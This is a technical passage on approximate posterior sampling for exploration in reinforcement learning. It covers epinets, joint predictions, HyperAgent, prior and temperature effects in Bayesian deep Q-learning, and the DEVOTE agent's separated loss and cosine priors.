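An agent samples from the joint posterior if it keeps one index for the whole episode. If it draws a new index in each state, it samples from the factorised posterior, and its probability of completing the path falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

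### The epinet

Osband and colleagues' own design, the epinet, is a small network that they attach to a conventional one. If the base network has output $\mu(x)$ and internal features $\phi(x)$, the combined output is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z).$$

The prior part $\sigma^P$ has fixed random weights that make predictions differ between indices before training, like a randomised prior function in an ensemble. The learnable part $\sigma^L$ adjusts these differences to fit the data. Training the epinet does not change the base network's features, so an epinet can be added to a pretrained network. Drawing another function requires rerunning only the small epinet.

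The training loss scores one output at a time, so it is not obvious how the epinet could learn dependence between outputs. One version for regression gives each training example $i$ a fixed random vector $c_i$ of length 1 and replaces the target $y_i$ with

$$y_i + \sigma\, c_i^\top z.$$

Each index has its own noisy copy of the dataset, as each ensemble member does in randomised least-squares value iteration, and selects a function fitted to that whole copy. The noise terms of two examples have correlation $c_i^\top c_j$, which is typically about 0.35 for an index with 8 dimensions and 0.18 for one with 30. As the number of dimensions grows, the noise terms become independent. Osband and colleagues prove that a linear epinet then converges to exact Bayesian linear regression, but their theorem does not cover deep networks.

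### Predicting several outcomes at once

Osband and colleagues judge uncertainty by joint predictions, which assign probabilities to combinations of outcomes. For inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_\tau$ with labels $y_1,\ldots,y_\tau$, an epistemic neural network predicts

$$\hat P(y_1,\ldots,y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \hat P(y_t \mid x_t, z)\Big].$$

An epistemic neural network computes the joint probability of several labels by multiplying their probabilities under each index and then averaging the products over indices. A conventional network can only multiply the labels' marginal probabilities, which treats the labels as independent.

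Suppose a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of "duck". People may disagree about the drawing, or they may all agree on a label that the network has not yet learnt. The prediction for one person's label is the same in both cases, but the joint prediction for two people's labels is different. If each person chooses at random, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. If they all agree, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 1/2.

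The joint log loss, $-\ln \hat P(y_1,\ldots,y_\tau)$, measures this difference. If ten people all choose "rabbit", the loss is 6.9 for a model that treats the labels as independent and 0.7 for one in which all the labels agree. Both models have a loss of 0.7 on a single label.

Osband and colleagues added an epinet to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The epinet hardly changed the classifier's accuracy or its loss on single labels. But with the epinet, the classifier's joint log loss was much lower than that of an ensemble of 100 classifiers, although the classifier and epinet together had fewer parameters than two ensemble members.

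### Why single predictions can mislead

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Predictions to Decisions* that good decisions require good joint predictions. They call the prediction of a single outcome "marginal". A marginal prediction in this sense differs from the marginal distribution of an action value, which describes beliefs about an average return and can distinguish ignorance from chance.

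One of their examples is a service that recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally likely types of user. Type 1 always likes film A and never likes film B, and type 2 does the reverse. Each type likes one of the remaining films, C and D, with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5.

| Recommendation | Chance of success if likes were independent | Actual chance of success |
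|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| C and D | 85% | 87% |

A service that uses only the average appeal of each film would recommend C and D. Recommending A and B is better because a user who dislikes A is certain to like B.

Another example is a bandit problem with $K$ actions. The agent knows that $K-1$ of them give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability on every try. The last action always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The prediction for a single try is the same for every action, so an agent that uses only these predictions cannot single out the last action as the informative one. If it chooses at random until it tries the last action, it loses $K/4$ in expected reward, or 250 with 1,000 actions. Thompson sampling tries the last action with probability 1/2 at each step until it does so, and loses only 0.5 in total.

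The agent in the bandit example fails because it does not distinguish uncertainty about the average rewards from randomness in individual rewards. This is not an argument against factorised posteriors. The actions are independent, so a factorised posterior over their average rewards is exactly right, and sampling from it is Thompson sampling. Only the film example depends on a relationship between different inputs, so it is the closer parallel to the binary tree.

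Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are sufficient in certain problems. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on $\tau$ outcomes, an agent that maximises expected reward under its own joint prediction loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of its prediction from the exact one. A divergence of 0.005 therefore limits the loss to 0.1. For bandits with $K$ actions, their version of Thompson sampling has regret over $T$ steps of at most

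$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K} + \Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2d}\Big)T.$$

This guarantee requires predicting very long sequences. With ten actions, $\tau$ must be 5,000 before the term containing it falls to 0.1 per step. Wen and colleagues expect similar results for reinforcement learning but do not prove them.

Another of their theorems concerns agents that discard old data and keep only a summary. Such an agent can make nearly optimal single predictions in the future only if its summary retains nearly all the information in the data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. An agent that discards covariances loses some of this information, as in the two-state example of Gaussian process temporal-difference learning.

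### The bandit and reinforcement-learning tests of 2023

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether networks with better joint predictions also make better decisions. Its agent, ENN-DQN, draws one index per episode and acts greedily on the selected Q-function. For a transition with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it trains on the error

$$\Big(f_\theta(s,z)_a - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{\theta^-}(s',z)_{a'}\Big)^2,$$

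where $\theta^-$ denotes an older copy of the weights. The same index appears in the estimate and its target, so each function learns from its own next values. This preserves the link between successive states, as separate targets do in an ensemble.

The experiments compared six designs: a plain network, an ensemble, an ensemble with randomised priors, dropout (which randomly switches off units), a linear hypermodel (which generates network weights from an index), and the epinet. The researchers first measured how well each design predicted one label and ten labels on artificial classification problems. They then used the same designs in a bandit problem with 1,000 actions and rewards determined by a random neural network. Each run lasted 50,000 steps.

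| Prediction quality measured on | Correlation with bandit performance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One label | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |
| Ten labels | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

The epinet had the lowest regret and took far less computation than a large ensemble. The pattern was similar on bsuite, a set of small reinforcement-learning tasks, where only joint prediction quality was clearly related to performance. The designs differed most on deep-sea exploration, where only the epinet and the ensemble with randomised priors consistently solved large grids. The plain ensemble and dropout did little better than a single network. The epinet was somewhat sensitive to the scale of its prior.

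The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because, after tuning, most designs predicted single labels about equally well, leaving little variation to correlate. The 0.73 correlation also comes from only six designs, run with several random seeds. The designs with randomised priors may have done well in both tests because their priors maintained uncertainty where data were missing.

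None of the six designs removed only the dependence between action values while keeping their marginal distributions the same. The 2016 comparison of Bootstrapped DQN with Thompson DQN, which switched heads at every step, came closer. However, the two agents also collected different data, so the marginals of their Q-functions may have differed.

### HyperAgent

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, combined an index with noisy rewards in an agent called HyperAgent. Only the last layer of its network depends on the index. With a table of states and actions, each value has the form

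$$Q(s,a,\xi) = \mu_{sa} + m_{sa}^\top \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a normally distributed index with $M$ dimensions. The vector $m_{sa}$ determines the size of the noise, since $m_{sa}^\top\xi$ has variance $\|m_{sa}\|^2$.

HyperAgent stores a random vector $\mathbf z_i$ of length 1 with each transition. After $N$ tries of an action,

$$m_{sa} = \frac{\sigma}{N+\beta}\Big(\sqrt\beta\,\mathbf z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf z_i\Big),$$

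where $\mathbf z_0$ represents the prior and $\beta$ its weight. If these vectors were exactly perpendicular, the squared length of the sum in brackets would be $N+\beta$, and the noise would have variance $\sigma^2/(N+\beta)$. This is how the variance of a posterior mean shrinks with data. Each new observation only adds one vector to the sum, so the agent does not have to go through its old data again.

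Random vectors are nearly perpendicular only in high dimensions. In one dimension ($M = 1$), they are random signs, which might cancel and leave a rarely tried action with almost no noise. Li and colleagues prove that if $M$ is proportional to the logarithm of the problem size and running time, then with high probability every variance stays within 50% of its target throughout learning. Standard results on random projections do not apply because the agent's earlier noise affects which data it collects next.

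In the theoretical analysis, the agent fixes the index for every state at the start of an episode and recomputes the means $\mu_{sa}$ backwards from these draws. Noise therefore passes back to earlier actions, as in randomised least-squares value iteration. The expected regret bound is of the same order, $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound requires prior means of at least $H$ and a noise scale $\sigma$ of at least $\sqrt6 H$.

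When values are stored in a table, HyperAgent and randomised least-squares value iteration both have to solve for them before each episode, so HyperAgent saves no computation and in fact needs slightly more. It does save computation when a neural network represents the values, but the guarantee does not cover that case. The deep version updates its network by gradient steps, so its means may not fully adjust to the current draw before the episode ends.

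HyperAgent solved deep-sea grids of up to 120 × 120, where the action that moved right was chosen at random separately for each row. The number of episodes it needed grew roughly in proportion to the side length, the best possible rate. ENN-DQN and an ensemble with randomised priors did worse. On a 20 × 20 grid, HyperAgent used 5% as many parameters as ENN-DQN.

Li and colleagues also tested HyperAgent on 26 Atari games with 2 million interactions per game. They compared it with double DQN, a refinement of DQN, using the same settings and the same network except for the last layer. Scores are multiples of the human score, and the interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results.

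| Agent | Interquartile mean | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN, same settings | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| HyperAgent | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.97 |

HyperAgent also outscored Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and three approximations to posterior sampling in seven of the eight Atari games that Li and colleagues considered hardest to explore. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are higher than typical performance during training. The comparison with double DQN is good evidence that the added layer and its noise help, but it does not separate the effect of correlated values from that of better exploration within individual states.

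### Wrong priors and wrong noise

A network can represent dependence between values and still have a poor posterior. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found that artificially shrinking an agent's uncertainty improved Bayesian deep Q-learning. In theory, an agent with the right prior and noise model has no reason to do this.

Their agent samples networks from an approximate posterior and follows one at a time. A temperature $T$ controls the spread by raising the posterior density to the power $1/T$, which multiplies every variance by $T$ if the posterior is normal. A temperature of 1 gives the original posterior, and 0 leaves only its most probable weights. Although they tuned the agent at temperature 1 on Breakout, one of the simplified Atari games in the MinAtar benchmark, lower temperatures worked better, even on Breakout. On the deep-sea problem, an ensemble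 trained to find the most probable weights also beat samples from the posterior.

O'Donoghue and colleagues made a similar adjustment in 2018 when they multiplied every standard deviation by 0.01. For normal distributions, this corresponds to a temperature of 0.0001.

A poor choice of prior explains part of the effect. Bayesian agents usually assume that network weights have a normal distribution, but van der Vaart and colleagues found that trained Q-networks had more extreme weights than a normal distribution predicts, and that a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted better. Switching to a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation improved results without further tuning. A prior learned from the weights of networks trained on other tasks improved them more, and nearly closed the performance gap between temperatures 0 and 1 in three MinAtar games. Neither prior changed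 the results much at temperature 0, so the improvement came mainly from better posterior samples.

The noise model was harder to correct. Squared-error training corresponds to assuming that temporal-difference errors are normally distributed. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested this assumption and the alternative of a logistic distribution in 19 environments, and rejected both in every one. Each test used 8,192 errors, enough to detect even small deviations, but the shapes of the distributions also varied greatly between environments. Dependence between values contributes to the problem. Two successive action values include the same future rewards, so their difference may not be normally distributed even if each value is.

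Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a distribution to the errors of a trained agent in each game and used it to train a new one. All the new agents did much worse than those trained with normal noise and a learned prior. The fitted distributions had sharp peaks, which probably made the networks difficult to train. With these distributions, temperature 1 beat temperature 0 in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing.

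### Uncertainty that disappears, leaks or goes stale

Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied further failures in September 2026 and designed an agent, DEVOTE, to address them. DEVOTE is optimistic, but its value network is an epistemic neural network that could also support posterior sampling.

DEVOTE's prior is designed to address uncertainty that can disappear where the agent has no data. The usual prior is a random network with ReLU units, which can be almost a straight line over the relevant range of inputs. If training cancels a straight line at two points, the line is also cancelled everywhere between them. DEVOTE instead uses a sum of cosine waves with random frequencies, and a length scale sets how quickly the sum varies.

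Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets after removing the middle third of the data along one input. They measured how often a badly predicted point from the gap received a higher uncertainty than a familiar point. The cosine prior did best, averaging 84%, compared with 75% for the ReLU prior and 73% for a bootstrapped ensemble. However, the ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the errors, at 0.30 compared with 0.18 for the cosine prior.

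A random prior can also leak into the bootstrapped targets. If the Q-function is a trainable network $f$ plus a fixed prior $g$, ordinary temporal-difference training fits $f$ as though the reward were

$$r + \gamma\, g(s',a',z) - g(s,a,z).$$

With no discounting, a transition with zero reward has an apparent reward of −5 if the prior is 3 at the first state-action pair and −2 at the next. The extra terms from the prior cancel along a path if $f$ fits them exactly. Otherwise, the fitting errors propagate back to earlier states.

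DEVOTE separates the two signals by writing the Q-function as $b(s,a) + (g + c + \rho)(s,a,z)$. The base network $b$ estimates the mean value, the corrector $c$ learns to cancel the prior, and $\rho$ carries any remaining uncertainty back from later states. The loss is a sum of three squared errors, where a dagger marks a quantity held fixed during the update:

$$\big(r + \gamma b^\dagger(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2 + \big((g+c)(s,a,z)\big)^2 + \big(\gamma (g+c+\rho)^\dagger(s',a',z) - \rho(s,a,z)\big)^2.$$

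Only $b$ learns from rewards. The ordinary loss also contains products of the networks' errors, so a mistake in one network can hide a mistake in another. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, any solution that minimises the separated loss for given targets also minimises the ordinary one.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the separated loss by training value networks for fixed policies. For a policy that swings up and balances a pole on a cart, networks trained with the separated loss predicted values more accurately than those trained with the ordinary loss, and they distinguished familiar from unfamiliar states better at every length scale tried. For the cheetah, a simulated running robot, the separated loss gave better uncertainty estimates only with smoother priors.

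The last problem is that networks can lose the ability to adapt. As the agent explores, uncertainty disappears in some places and remains in others, so the exploration policy has to keep changing. DEVOTE uses soft resets, which periodically move the weights of $\rho$ and the exploration policy part of the way towards new random values. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without resets stayed in the first corridor while more and more of its units became inactive, but an agent with soft resets reached the other corridor. Inactive units don't fully explain the poor exploration, because moderate resets removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little.

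### DEVOTE's results

Diaz-Bone and colleagues first removed all rewards and measured how much of each environment the agents visited. DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and more of the cheetah's possible velocities than any competing method, and it equalled the best competitor on a 50 × 50 deep-sea grid. They then tested DEVOTE on two tasks where an easily earned reward can lead the agent into a dead end. In one, a four-legged robot must walk around a wall to reach a goal, and in the other, a robot arm must carry a cube to a distant target. DEVOTE had the highest return in both. All these comparisons used five random seeds.

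Removing one component at a time showed that their importance depends on the environment:

| Component | Deep-sea grid | Spiral maze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated loss | Helps | Helps | Among the most important |
| Cosine prior | Matters little | Helps | Among the most important |
| Soft resets | Not singled out | Most important | Helps less |

The prior matters little on the grid because each cell has its own input, so almost any random function can distinguish the cells. In the other two environments, the results depended strongly on the prior's length scale. A quickly varying prior worked better in the maze, while a smooth one worked better for the cheetah. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each environment by measuring exploration in that environment, which may have given DEVOTE an advantage over the other methods.

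### Signed and absolute remainders

The version of $\rho$ above carries back signed remainders, but DEVOTE uses their absolute values, $|g+c|$, because the agent explored better with them. This result depends on how the agent uses its draws, so it does not by itself show that covariances between action values are unnecessary.

In the running example, suppose the corrector has cancelled the prior everywhere except for UP in $s_4$, where it leaves a random remainder $e_z$ with mean 0 and variance $v$. Under the uniform policy, the signed version gives the three UP actions the values $e_z$, $e_z/2$ and $e_z/4$. These values have the same covariance matrix as the joint posterior. The absolute version gives them $|e_z|$, $|e_z|/2$ and $|e_z|/4$, which are positive for every index.

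DEVOTE does not follow one index. It averages over indices to obtain a single bonus for each action:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\rho(s,a,z) + |(g+c)(s,a,z)|\big].$$

| How the agent uses its draws | Signed values in $\rho$ | Absolute values in $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one index for the whole episode | UP in all three states with probability 1/2 | Always UP |
| Averages over many indices | No preference in $s_0$ or $s_2$ | Always UP |

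Averaging signed values cancels the information the agent needs in $s_0$ and $s_2$. With the eight indices DEVOTE uses, the cancellation would be incomplete, and the small remaining average could steer the agent away from the unexplored action as easily as towards it. Absolute values do not cancel when averaged, so an optimistic agent of this kind can benefit from them even if they describe its beliefs poorly.

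In posterior sampling, using absolute values would remove the draws in which an uncertain action looks bad. Like summed standard deviations, absolute values would also overstate uncertainty on long paths, so an agent that sampled them would keep exploring those paths long after a correct posterior had made them unattractive.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues included a posterior-sampling agent among those they compared with DEVOTE, an ensemble that followed one member per episode. It explored the spiral maze well but gained little elsewhere. However, it used ReLU priors and lacked the separated loss, and the reward-free tests measured coverage, which posterior sampling is not designed to maximise. A more direct test of the covariances would use DEVOTE's network with signed remainders and compare one index per episode with a separate index for each state. With the network's weights held fixed, both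 versions would have identical marginals, so any difference in behaviour would come from the dependence between states.
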